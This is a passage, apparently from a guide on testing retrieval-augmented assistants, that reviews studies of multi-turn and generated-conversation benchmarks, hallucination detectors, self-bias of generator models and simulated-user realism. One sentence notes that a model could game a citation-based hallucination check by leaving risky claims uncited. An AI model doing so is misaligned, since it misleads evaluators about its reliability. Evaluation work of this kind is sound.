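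Even when the search found every supporting passage for both the original question and the conversation, the answers in conversation were 11.6 points worse. The models had trouble combining facts from different turns. Repeating the earlier clues in later messages fully restored performance for the methods that rewording hardly affected, and partly restored it for the others. A developer who sees performance drop in conversation can run all three forms to find out whether to work on the search or on how the assistant uses the conversation.

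Handa and Azad ran every question five times, and the results varied more in conversation. The average gap between a question's good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) grew 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while the good runs got only 1.9 points worse. An assistant that gets a conversation right once may therefore fail the next time, so the bank needs to run each conversation several times to know how reliable its assistant is.

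### A live simulated user

In RAG-DIVE, a tool by Brehme and colleagues, a model writes each user message after reading the system's last reply, so it can react to mistakes. In one conversation, the user asked when a music video came out, and the system gave the song's release date. The simulated user replied, "I meant the music video." A stored question could not have corrected the system this way, but such corrections made up only 1.5% of the questions.

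The conversations differ every time, so the scores could vary too. Brehme and colleagues ran the test ten times with 100 five-turn conversations and ten times with 100 seven-turn ones. Across six metrics, the standard deviation never exceeded 0.03, and the largest gap between a metric's highest and lowest score was 0.07. In the five-turn runs, the share of correct answers stayed between 94% and 98%.

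The questions themselves were much less stable. Across five runs on the same documents, only 39% of the opening questions were distinct in meaning, but by the fifth turn 99% were. The averages are repeatable, but two systems can't be compared question by question because hardly any late question appears twice.

If the standard deviation across runs is 0.01, as it is for correctness, two systems tested once each need to differ by about 3 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If it is 0.03, they need to differ by about 8 points. The required differences would be slightly larger on new material, because the runs all used the same 100 Wikipedia articles.

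Brehme and colleagues then damaged the system on purpose to see whether the test would notice:

| Change to the system | Correct answers | Relevant passages found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| No conversation history | 85% | 50% |
| Only the last three utterances kept | 97% | 95% |
| One passage instead of ten | 90% | 60% |

The test caught the severe faults. It didn't detect any harm from forgetting all but the last three utterances, probably because the simulated user rarely referred further back. To test whether its assistant remembers something from ten minutes earlier, a bank has to plan questions that depend on that information.

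A live user can also ask about things outside its document. Two reviewers judged that 12.5% of 200 questions couldn't be answered from the document, typically because the system had mentioned something from elsewhere and the user asked about that. The stored answer was then that the document didn't cover the question. If another page in the collection does cover it, a system that finds that page and answers correctly will lose marks.

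Brehme and colleagues compared the live test with single questions from SQuAD, an older set of questions about Wikipedia, on an industrial partner's system. The system answered 96% of questions correctly in conversation and 99% as single questions, but its faithfulness score was 0.61 in conversation and 0.93 on single questions. It used only the user's latest message as its search query, so it often received the wrong passages. It presumably still answered correctly by relying on memory or earlier turns. A test that measured only correctness would have missed most of the problem. The same changes to the system, such as supplying only one passage, did serious damage in both tests.

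### Checking citations when there is no fixed document

HalluHard, published in February 2026, also generates the user's turns during the test, but it has no document to base the answers on. Fan and colleagues wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, a model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

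Outside coding, the judge works through five claims from each reply:

1. It extracts a claim together with its citation.
2. It searches the web for the source, in up to five rounds, until it has enough evidence.
3. It opens the pages or PDFs in full and selects the most relevant text, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

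On more than 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source was right and 88% of the time about whether the content was right. The two annotators agreed with each other on 93% of the content verdicts.

For coding, the judge reads the whole reply and looks for invented packages, functions or arguments. One mistake is enough to fail the reply. The average in this table therefore mixes shares of claims with shares of replies:

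| Model, February 2026 | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

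Newer models have since replaced all of these, so we can infer little from these rates about today's best assistants, but some of the pattern is still useful for designing a test. Web search greatly improved answers to research and medical questions, but it didn't improve GPT-5.2's answers to legal questions. Claude's advantage over GPT-5.2 on research questions may come partly from its choice of sources. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models couldn't open.

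The judge checks only claims with a citation. A model could lower its rate by leaving the riskier claims uncited, so the share of uncited claims is also worth reporting. The bank could adapt the method by telling its assistant to cite a page from the collection for every claim. The judge would then have to open only the cited page to check each claim.

### Testing the detectors

Some companies run a hallucination detector alongside their assistant, usually another model that flags unsupported replies before or after the customer sees them. Generated conversations can test the detector too. The detector is tested on the mistakes in the assistant's turns, so each mistake needs a reliable label.

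In *DiaHalu*, an early example, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 talk to each other, and experts labelled the 1,103 resulting dialogues. The experts found hallucinations in 43% of all dialogues and in 46% of those about factual knowledge. As a detector, GPT-4 found only 38% of the faulty dialogues, although it was right about 75% of those it flagged. More recently, *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a detector on the 210 *DiaHalu* dialogues in which a user tries to complete a task, such as making a booking.

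The mistakes in *DiaHalu* arose naturally, but they came from old models, and experts had to find every one. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead started with correct conversations and inserted mistakes. GPT-4o wrote both sides of 202 conversations based on Korean financial documents, and people reviewed them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then changed a few words in a reply, such as a number, or replaced the passages so that they no longer answered the question. The final set has 404 faulty samples and 404 correct ones. *DialFork* (2026) also inserts one type of error at one point in each dialogue, but its errors break a set procedure, for example by skipping an identity check.

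Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best detector on *K-FinHallu*. It found 84% of the faulty replies, and 88% of the replies it flagged were faulty. Refusals were harder to judge. The leading closed models could tell when an assistant had wrongly refused to answer, but they often treated a justified refusal as a mistake too. A bank that used such a detector to correct its assistant might train it to stop saying "I don't know".

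One drawback of inserted errors is that their difficulty depends on the model that inserts them. When GPT-4o wrote irrelevant replies, they were usually off topic, and the detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 93% of them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them, it used related facts from the same document, and the detector caught only 68%.

The other drawback is that the mix of errors differs from that in real use. Contradictions were the most common type in the test. Cho and colleagues found that contradictions made up only 20% of 224 confirmed hallucinations in a financial chatbot already in use. Unsupported additions made up 37%, and answers to unanswerable questions made up 29%.

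A balanced test also makes warnings look more reliable than they will be in practice. Half of the replies in *K-FinHallu* are faulty, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about 11% of the correct ones. Cho and colleagues estimate that 21.9% of the chatbot's replies contained hallucinations. At that rate, only 68% of the detector's warnings would be correct if its error rates stayed the same. With an assistant that hallucinates in 5% of its replies, the figure would be 28%, and staff would mostly be checking good answers. The developer should recalculate the share of correct warnings using their own assistant's hallucination rate.

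### How much information the turns contain

MTRAG's 842 tasks come from only 110 conversations. As with the hand checks of reference answers, turns from the same conversation aren't independent, so the effective sample size is smaller than 842.

The usual correction uses the average number of turns per conversation, *m*, and the correlation between results from the same conversation, ρ. For *n* scored turns,

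effective number of turns = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

MTRAG has 7.7 turns per conversation. With a correlation of 0.2, which is an assumption here, the result is

842 / (1 + 6.7 × 0.2) = 842 / 2.34 ≈ 360

The 842 tasks then contain about as much information as 360 independent ones. For a system that gets 80% right, the 95% margin of error is 4.1 points rather than the 2.7 points that 842 independent tasks would give. The result depends a good deal on the correlation:

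| Correlation within a conversation | Effective number of turns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 842 |
| 0.1 | 504 |
| 0.2 | 360 |
| 0.5 | 194 |

Each additional turn in a conversation adds less information than the one before. At a correlation of 0.2, a conversation of any length gives no more information than five independent turns, so a developer who wants more precise scores should add conversations instead of lengthening them. The bank's plan to score one turn in each of 200 conversations avoids this problem, except where several conversations use the same page.

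A developer who scores every turn can calculate the margin of error without guessing the correlation between turns in a conversation. A program draws whole conversations at random from the results, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original test, and then calculates the score. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the scores give the margin of error. To compare two assistants on the same fixed prefixes or questions, the program should draw the same conversations for both and record the difference in their scores each time. If a conversation was run more than once, all its runs must be drawn together, because running the same 200 conversations five times doesn't produce 1,000 different ones.

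## How generated questions differ from real ones, and whether they rank systems the same way

Generated questions can give a wrong picture of how assistants will do in use, and there are three ways this can happen. Suppose three assistants would be right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time with real customers:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B | Assistant C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 80% | 70% | 60% | |
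| Inflated scores | 90% | 80% | 70% | All three look better than they are |
| Compressed gaps | 82% | 80% | 78% | The order is right but could easily be chance |
| Changed ranking | 72% | 78% | 60% | The bank picks the wrong assistant |

Inflated scores do little harm if the bank only wants to choose between assistants, but they matter when it decides whether one is good enough to launch. Compressed gaps mean the bank needs more conversations to choose, roughly four times as many if the gap between two assistants is halved. A changed ranking is the worst of the three because more conversations of the same kind would only make the bank more confident in the wrong choice.

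### Human and generated conversations about the same documents

Katsis and colleagues built MTRAG and its generated companion, MTRAG-S, on the same four document collections: part of Wikipedia, posts from a financial advice forum, US government websites and a cloud provider's technical pages. Any differences between the two sets therefore can't come from the choice of collections.

Thirteen professional annotators wrote the human conversations. They started from seed questions and, as in the work of Fadnis and colleagues, corrected a live RAG system's passages and replies as they went. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, and the annotators made repairs in 92% of turns in the final conversations. Reviewers then rejected 16 of the 126 conversations.

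MTRAG's annotators were paid and had no problem of their own to solve. They had instructions to write six to nine turns, make about a quarter of the questions unanswerable, and ask questions that needed different passages. They were also told that good conversations contain questions whose answers need correcting. Bank customers don't try to expose an assistant's mistakes or use as many pages as possible, so MTRAG may be harder than real use in some respects.

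For MTRAG-S, Mixtral 8x22B wrote 200 conversations using an extended version of the method from Lee and colleagues. The two sets share the same question types, but they look quite different:

| Average | MTRAG (human) | MTRAG-S (generated) |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 7.7 | 5.9 |
| Words per question | 8.6 | 13.7 |
| Words per answer | 97.2 | 72.4 |
| Relevant passages per question | 2.8 | 4.1 |
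| Different relevant passages per conversation | 16.9 | 4.6 |

The last two rows look contradictory because the generated conversations reuse the same passages so often. An MTRAG conversation has 20.9 relevant passages, counting repeats, and 16.9 of them are distinct, so most questions need a new passage. An MTRAG-S conversation has about six questions with four relevant passages each, but fewer than five distinct passages in total, so each passage comes up roughly five times. An assistant could do well on MTRAG-S by keeping the passages from its first search. Part of this gap must come from the annotators' instructions to vary the passages.

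Many of Mixtral's supposedly unanswerable questions had at least a partial answer in the documents. In longer conversations, the user tended to repeat questions and the assistant was more likely to make things up, so Katsis and colleagues limited conversations to eight turns.

They then compared the faithfulness of five models on both sets, giving each model the relevant passages. The middle column here leaves out the questions that the documents can't fully answer:

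| Model | MTRAG, all questions | MTRAG, answerable only | MTRAG-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (wrote MTRAG-S) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

Every model scored higher on the generated conversations, but much of the increase comes from the shortage of unanswerable questions. MTRAG gives a model zero for answering one of those, and Mixtral never declined when it should have. On answerable questions alone, the first four models score within 0.04 of their MTRAG-S results.

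Mixtral still gains 0.11, and it accounts for most of the narrowing of the gap between the best and worst models. That gap shrinks from 0.14 on MTRAG's answerable questions to 0.06 on MTRAG-S, but among the other four models it shrinks only from 0.05 to 0.04. On a second faithfulness measure, which compares the reply with the passages by meaning, Mixtral rises from fourth place to first.

One likely reason is that Mixtral wrote the earlier replies in every MTRAG-S prefix, so it continues a conversation in its own style. But Mixtral also had the lowest score on the human conversations, so it had the most room to improve. Results from a single generator can't separate these explanations.

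### What students asked a university chatbot

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared generated questions with real ones from future users of a chatbot they were preparing for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot answers questions about timetables, scholarships and administrative procedures. Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. In a survey, 89 students supplied 322 questions about their studies that they had recently needed answered.

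| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share of questions about the three most-needed sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions without a usable static source | 0% | 49% |

A typical generated question was "What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students wrote things like "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?"

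The topics also differed. Class schedules accounted for 27% of the students' questions but 8% of the generated ones. The academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions and none of Gemini Notebook's. Internships came up four times as often in the generated set as in the survey, and thesis procedures five times as often.

The 49% of student questions that the chatbot couldn't answer from a single stored page matter most for a factuality test. These questions depended on the student's own circumstances, needed live information or were too vague. The right response might be to ask what the student means, direct them to an office or admit that the answer isn't available. The generated set doesn't test any of these responses because Gemini Notebook wrote every question from a page that answers it.

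For the 165 student questions that did have a source, Kucia and Gawlik checked whether it appeared in the top five search results. They tried two databases, one of them with and without added keyword search:

| Search method | Generated | Students | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| By meaning, Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| By meaning and keywords, Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

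Scores on the generated questions are inflated by 29 to 37 percentage points. The different sizes of the sets don't explain this, because when Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, the combined search never scored below 82%. The gap also remained after they controlled for subject. Class schedules were an exception, because a short real question like "Timetable?" easily matches the main schedule page, while the generated questions on that subject were needlessly complicated.

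The generated questions also favour the slowest method. Long questions contain many words from the documents, which helps keyword search, but short ones contain few words for it to match. A team that relied on the generated questions would choose a search that takes eight times as long as the fastest one, and these students would not benefit.

Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversed ranking, which is a little too strong. On 165 questions, 54.5% and 52.7% are 90 and 87 correct results, and a difference of three could easily be chance. It's safer to conclude that the advantage of adding keywords disappeared. The combined search and ChromaDB also have identical results on all five measures reported for the student questions. This is surprising for two different methods and worth checking before anyone relies on the exact figures.

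Real questions can also make a poor test. Kucia and Gawlik calculated that a system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would succeed on 54.5% of the student questions, as often as the best real search method, but on only 23.3% of the generated ones. A quarter of the student questions with a source needed the same page, the academic calendar, so a system can score well by finding a few popular pages. The generated questions are a better test of whether the search works across the whole collection.

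The survey is an imperfect record of real use. People may put less effort into a survey than into asking for help, which would make the questions shorter. The students also contributed between three and four questions each, so the 322 questions aren't independent. Most importantly for conversations, the survey collected only single questions, so it couldn't record follow-ups. A student who typed "Timetable?" into the chatbot would probably add a course or year in the next message.

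The default settings may also exaggerate the gap. Asking the generator for short questions and giving it a list of common subjects should produce questions closer to what students ask, although the developer would still have to know which subjects are common.

### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau, written τ, measures how well two rankings agree. It looks at every possible pair of systems and asks whether both tests put them in the same order:

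τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose human questions rank four assistants A, B, C, D and generated questions rank them B, A, C, D. Of the six pairs, five keep their order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and a value near 0 means that one ranking is little help in predicting the other. For the five models on MTRAG and MTRAG-S, only Command R+ and Llama change places on the main faithfulness measure, so τ is 0.8.

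In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx used this measure to find out which development decisions can be based on generated questions. They had four sets of about 100 human questions each. Two sets came from public datasets. The other two, Launchpad and Sales, contained questions people had asked assistants already in use at the software company Pega. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each set's document collection.

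In the human data, an expert kept only the relevant and sensible questions for Launchpad, and the reference answers for both Pega sets were edited versions of the assistants' replies. Even so, the human questions were often more general or vaguer than GPT-4o's. For one public dataset, a human question was how many state parks Virginia has, while a generated one was which award a particular actor had won at a particular film festival.

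In the first experiment, the answering model stayed the same and only the search settings changed. One system received a single passage, one received up to five, and two received up to ten, with or without a minimum standard of relevance. The human and generated questions mostly agreed on the order:

| How the answers or passages were scored | Average τ over the four datasets |
|---|---|
| BLEU (matching word sequences) | 0.84 |
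| ROUGE (word overlap) | 0.67 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.67 |
| Context precision (whether the most useful passages come first) | 0.08 |

These figures support using generated questions to tune a search, but not very strongly. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated tests would agree perfectly about 4% of the time and reach a rank correlation of at least 0.67 about 17% of the time. Van Elburg and colleagues didn't test for significance because there were so few systems. The agreement on several datasets makes chance a less likely explanation, but the settings were easy to rank because more passages usually gave better answers. Almost any reasonable test should show that one passage is worse than ten.

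The value for context precision is low because the generated questions barely separated the four settings. All four scored high, since the top passage was usually enough. On most of the human sets, the system with a single passage did clearly worse. A developer who looked only at the generated scores might retrieve one passage to save money, and then find that real questions need several.

The second experiment kept the search the same and varied the answering model among GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which was missing from the Sales comparison. The rankings from generated and real questions often disagreed. For some combinations of dataset and scoring method, τ was negative, which means the generated questions put more pairs of models in the wrong order than in the right one.

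Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the models' different writing styles made their scores more sensitive to how a question was phrased, and that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on questions it wrote. The style of the reference answers can't fully explain the disagreement, because it also appeared in measures that don't use a reference answer. Refusals may also have contributed, since they scored zero on the other measures and vague human questions probably lead a cautious model to refuse more often than specific generated ones do.

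The answering model is usually harder to choose correctly than the number of passages. The bank can use generated questions with some confidence to compare different numbers of passages, but it shouldn't choose one model over another because it scores slightly higher on those questions.

### How much depends on the generator

A comparison with more systems gives a more encouraging result, at least on average. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had 13 models write questions from the passages in 12 existing datasets. They then tested the same models on these questions and on the human-written ones, which a model had first rewritten to make sense on their own. The models answered without seeing the passages, so the test measured knowledge rather than faithfulness.

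They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which also runs from −1 to 1 but gives extra weight to systems that move several places. These are the results for a mix of five generators and for some of the individual ones:

| Generator | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of five models | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 |
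| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The open-ended results are more relevant to conversations, and they are mostly worse. They are also uncertain. With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.61 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.1, which should have made them easier to rank than the close competitors a bank is likely to consider.

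A stronger generator didn't reliably produce a better ranking. GPT-4.1 is far more capable than Gemma 3 27B, but the ranking from its open-ended questions agreed less with the ranking from human questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, so there was almost no difference between models to measure. Majurski and Matuszek found that longer questions tended to inflate scores more, probably because the extra detail helps a model find the answer. They had told the generators to include everything needed to understand each question on its own, which partly explains the extra detail.

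Careful human checking doesn't solve the problem of easy questions. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of DROP, a reading test that requires reasoning about numbers in a passage, and CondaQA, one that requires understanding negation. Researchers who compared the generated questions and edits with the originals often preferred the generated ones because they followed the instructions more closely. The score comparison used only generated items that one author had judged valid and whose answers at least two of three people agreed on.

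On DROP, the scores were inflated but the order didn't change:

| Model | Human questions (F1) | Generated questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (wrote the questions) | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 |

The gap between the first- and last-ranked systems shrank from 24 points to 16. GPT-4 Turbo gained 22.5 points on its own questions, about as much as GPT-4o and Llama, so there is no clear sign that it had an advantage on them.

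The ranking changed on CondaQA, whose strictest measure counts how often a model answers a question correctly for a passage and all three edited versions of it. Llama 3.3 70B came first on the human version with 51.2% and last on the generated one with 36.4%, while o3-mini rose from 41.9% to 52.3%. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human ones, even just for comparing models. But judging from the percentages, each version has only about 44 sets of passages, so each score has a margin of error of around 15 points. Llama's drop is a good reason for caution, but some of it could be due to chance.

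### Whether models do better on tests they wrote

If a model does better than it should on its own questions, researchers call this self-bias. A high score alone doesn't prove it, because the model may simply be good or the questions easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, therefore compare each model with a group of other models on two tests:

relative score = the model's accuracy / the average accuracy of the group

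self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on a human-written test

Suppose a model gets 66% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, and 50% on a human test, where the group also averages 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

Across seven generators, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. With a group average of 60%, this would add about 6 points to a model's score in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding, enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

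Yuan and colleagues then tried to separate the causes. To measure the effect of style, they had a model reword human questions and left the answers alone. To measure the effect of wrong answers, they kept the human questions and had the model supply the answers. They used o3-mini in place of human annotators to estimate the effect of subject choice:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
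|---|---|---|
| The model repeats its own wrong reference answers | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| It asks about subjects it is good at | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| It finds its own wording easier | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong reference answers had by far the largest effect on self-bias. These generators had no documents to work from, so they probably made more mistakes than one that can copy a fact from a document, such as an overseas fee from a bank's website. Self-bias should be much smaller in a document-grounded test if people have also checked the answers, but the effects of subject and wording would remain.

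*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) examines self-bias in tasks without a single correct answer, mainly translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, for all three models to translate into English. When a model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, it ranked itself first on average.

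To separate writing the test from judging it, Xu and colleagues also had an unrelated program score the translations. The figures here are the average number of places by which a model's position improved on its own test, compared with the tests made by the other two:

| | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the test, and an unrelated program scores it | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
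| The model writes the test and judges the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

With only three systems in the ranking, a difference of half a place is large. Judging increased the bias for all three models, which is a good reason not to use the generator to grade the assistants.

The bias was much weaker when the models wrote the original texts in English. In Bemba and Aymara, each model kept repeating its own phrases, and Gemini often got stuck on the same words. Each model translated its own odd text better than the others did. In English, all three wrote varied text that was harder to tell apart.

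The researchers also tried ordinary chatbot requests, with each model again serving as both writer and judge. They report almost no self-bias in English and Korean, which is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in both languages, nearly the same as in Bemba. A bank with English-speaking customers has less to worry about than one that tests in a language its generator writes badly, but it can't assume that its tests are free of self-bias.

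Search tests show a similar pattern. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 human search queries with 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older model. Systems generally scored higher on the generated queries, and those built on GPT-4 tended to benefit most when GPT-4 wrote the queries or rated relevance. The systems' ranking changed less than their scores. The study used only 31 generated queries from one collection, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

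### Studies that found no self-bias

Two other studies found little or no advantage. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a method for writing questions that draw out social prejudice, such as sexist assumptions. It reports that models gave biased answers about as often to questions written by their own model family as to questions written by others. The questions had no reference answer for a model to repeat, so the largest cause of the advantage in the work by Yuan and colleagues couldn't arise.

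*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) tested whether models can spot the part of a text that doesn't belong. For each model family that generated a test, it subtracted the other families' average accuracy from that family's own. The difference was −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude. No family had the best model on the test it wrote.

This calculation can miss self-bias because it doesn't account for how good the models are to begin with. If a family is normally five points behind the others and ties them on its own test, the difference is zero even though it gained five points. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by using a human-written test as the baseline. The result shows that a generator's family doesn't always win its own test, but it doesn't rule out that writing the test helped.

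Together, these studies suggest that self-bias depends on the task and is largest when the generator makes many mistakes or writes in a distinctive way. The faithfulness scores in MTRAG-S don't use reference answers, so they can't reward repeated wrong answers, but the prefixes are full of Mixtral's own replies. Checking the reference answers is therefore not enough for a conversation test.

### Reducing the generator's advantage

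Yuan and colleagues tested several remedies together. The generators share their lists of subjects, reword one another's questions, and look at one another's answers before settling on a reference answer. The final test then mixes questions from all the generators and takes more from those whose results agree best with the overall results. In mathematics, the main steps had these effects:

| Test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human test |
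|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| With shared subjects, rewording and corrected answers | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| Also mixing questions from several generators equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| Also giving some generators more weight | 0.014 | 0.94 |

An equal mix of several generators gets most of the benefit of the full method, which used about 30% more tokens and is much harder to set up. If a model wrote one question in five, any advantage on its own questions counts for only a fifth as much in its total score, and the other models also get an advantage on the questions they wrote.

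Xu and colleagues had some success reducing self-bias by making the test more varied. They had each model write 200 texts and kept the 50 that were least like the model's other texts. GPT's self-bias was 0.20 places on these texts, compared with 0.30 on the 50 most repetitive ones. Gemini's fell from 0.24 to 0.17, and Claude's disappeared. For conversations, a developer could generate four times as many as needed and drop the most similar ones, provided that this doesn't remove the common questions customers really repeat.

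The bank can also measure self-bias directly. Suppose it is choosing between an assistant based on GPT and one based on Claude, and each model family writes half the conversations. With invented scores, the results might be:

| | GPT-written half | Claude-written half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT assistant | 88% | 82% | 85% |
| Claude assistant | 85% | 87% | 86% |

The GPT assistant leads by three points on the half that GPT wrote and trails by five on the other. This is an eight-point swing, so each assistant gains an average of four points over its rival when its own family wrote the questions. A bank that used only GPT's half would have chosen the GPT assistant, but the combined scores are too close to decide. Because both assistants answered both halves, a difference in their general ability or in the difficulty of the halves can't produce the swing by itself. The swing could still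 be chance, so the bank should calculate a margin of error for it, as for any other difference.

Mixing generators doesn't correct errors they share. If every generator writes longer and more detailed questions than customers do, both assistants will still score too high, and a search that depends on those details will still look better than it is.

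## How simulated users differ from people in conversation

Simulated users tend to ask long, detailed questions, but they also differ from people in how much they reveal at once, how they react when the assistant gets something wrong, and when they stop. Suppose a bank customer wants to know what cash withdrawals will cost on holiday. A person might type "card fees abroad?", read the answer, and only then ask about cash and mention having a Plus account. A model playing the customer is more likely to open with a polite paragraph that covers the country, the account and the cash. The assistant can then answer everything from one good search, so the bank doesn't learn whether the assistant can follow a conversation.

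### How much users reveal at once

In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave people and simulated users the same kinds of task: planning a trip, a meal, a gift or a way to learn a skill. The 146 people had 2,124 conversations with AI assistants, and the simulated users, played by GPT models, had 1,856.

| | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Turns per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
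| Tokens the user wrote per turn | 37 | 178 |
| Conversations with only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| Conversations in which the user promised to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |
| Conversations in which the user was polite, not just neutral | 4.7% | 99.8% |

In most tasks, simulated users were more likely to ask for a complete plan at the start, while people built theirs step by step. People's questions also depended more on earlier turns, and such questions make search hard. But both groups usually sketched the whole plan before going into detail, in 94% of the human conversations and 84% of the simulated ones.

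The people talked to assistants from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. This difference doesn't explain why people gave so little praise, because they also gave no feedback in 76.5% of their conversations with GPT assistants. However, people averaged about 14 conversations each, which may have made them brisker than usual.

People reported more hallucinations in their own conversations than outside annotators found in the simulated ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people asked for more specific things, such as weather forecasts and web addresses, which the assistants couldn't supply reliably. If so, a test with simulated users would miss some of the requests most likely to make an assistant invent something. But the difference may also be because the assistants' replies to people were 2.6 times as long as their replies to simulated users, which left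 more room for mistakes, and because people were checking answers to their own requests.

### Comparing many dialogues at once

A message such as "Thanks, that's very clear" is believable from a simulated customer, so a judge who reads dialogues one at a time could accept every dialogue without noticing that nearly half of the messages contain praise. To find such patterns, a developer has to label the messages in many real and simulated dialogues and compare how often each label appears.

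Total variation distance measures how far apart two sets of totals are. If *pᵢ* is the share of real messages with label *i* and *qᵢ* is the share of simulated ones, then

distance = ½ × Σ |*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

With invented figures for the bank, the calculation looks like this:

| Feedback in the message | Real customers | Simulated customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
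| Praise | 5% | 45% | 40 points |
| Complaint | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, so the distance is half that, or 40. 40% of the simulated messages would need a different label for the two groups to match. A distance of 0 means the two mixes of labels are identical, and 100 means the groups share no labels.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) use this measure in a framework called realsim. They selected 1,000 real dialogues from two public collections of chatbot logs, covering 16 domains from cybersecurity to songwriting. In each dialogue, the user spent at least four turns on a single task. A model summarised the task in under 20 words, and simulated users then attempted it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant.

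The framework compares eight features of the dialogues: their length, style and errors, what users are trying to do, the feedback they give, and the emotions, personal details and knowledge they reveal.

Liu, Yun and colleagues tested seven ways to simulate users. One was UserLM-8b, a small model trained on real users' messages. The other six prompted GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 to play either "a human user" or a persona suited to the task, such as an adult newly diagnosed with diabetes.

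| User | Turns | Words per conversation | Distance from real users: feedback | Distance from real users: personal details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 7.0 | 150 | | |
| UserLM-8b | 7.4 | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
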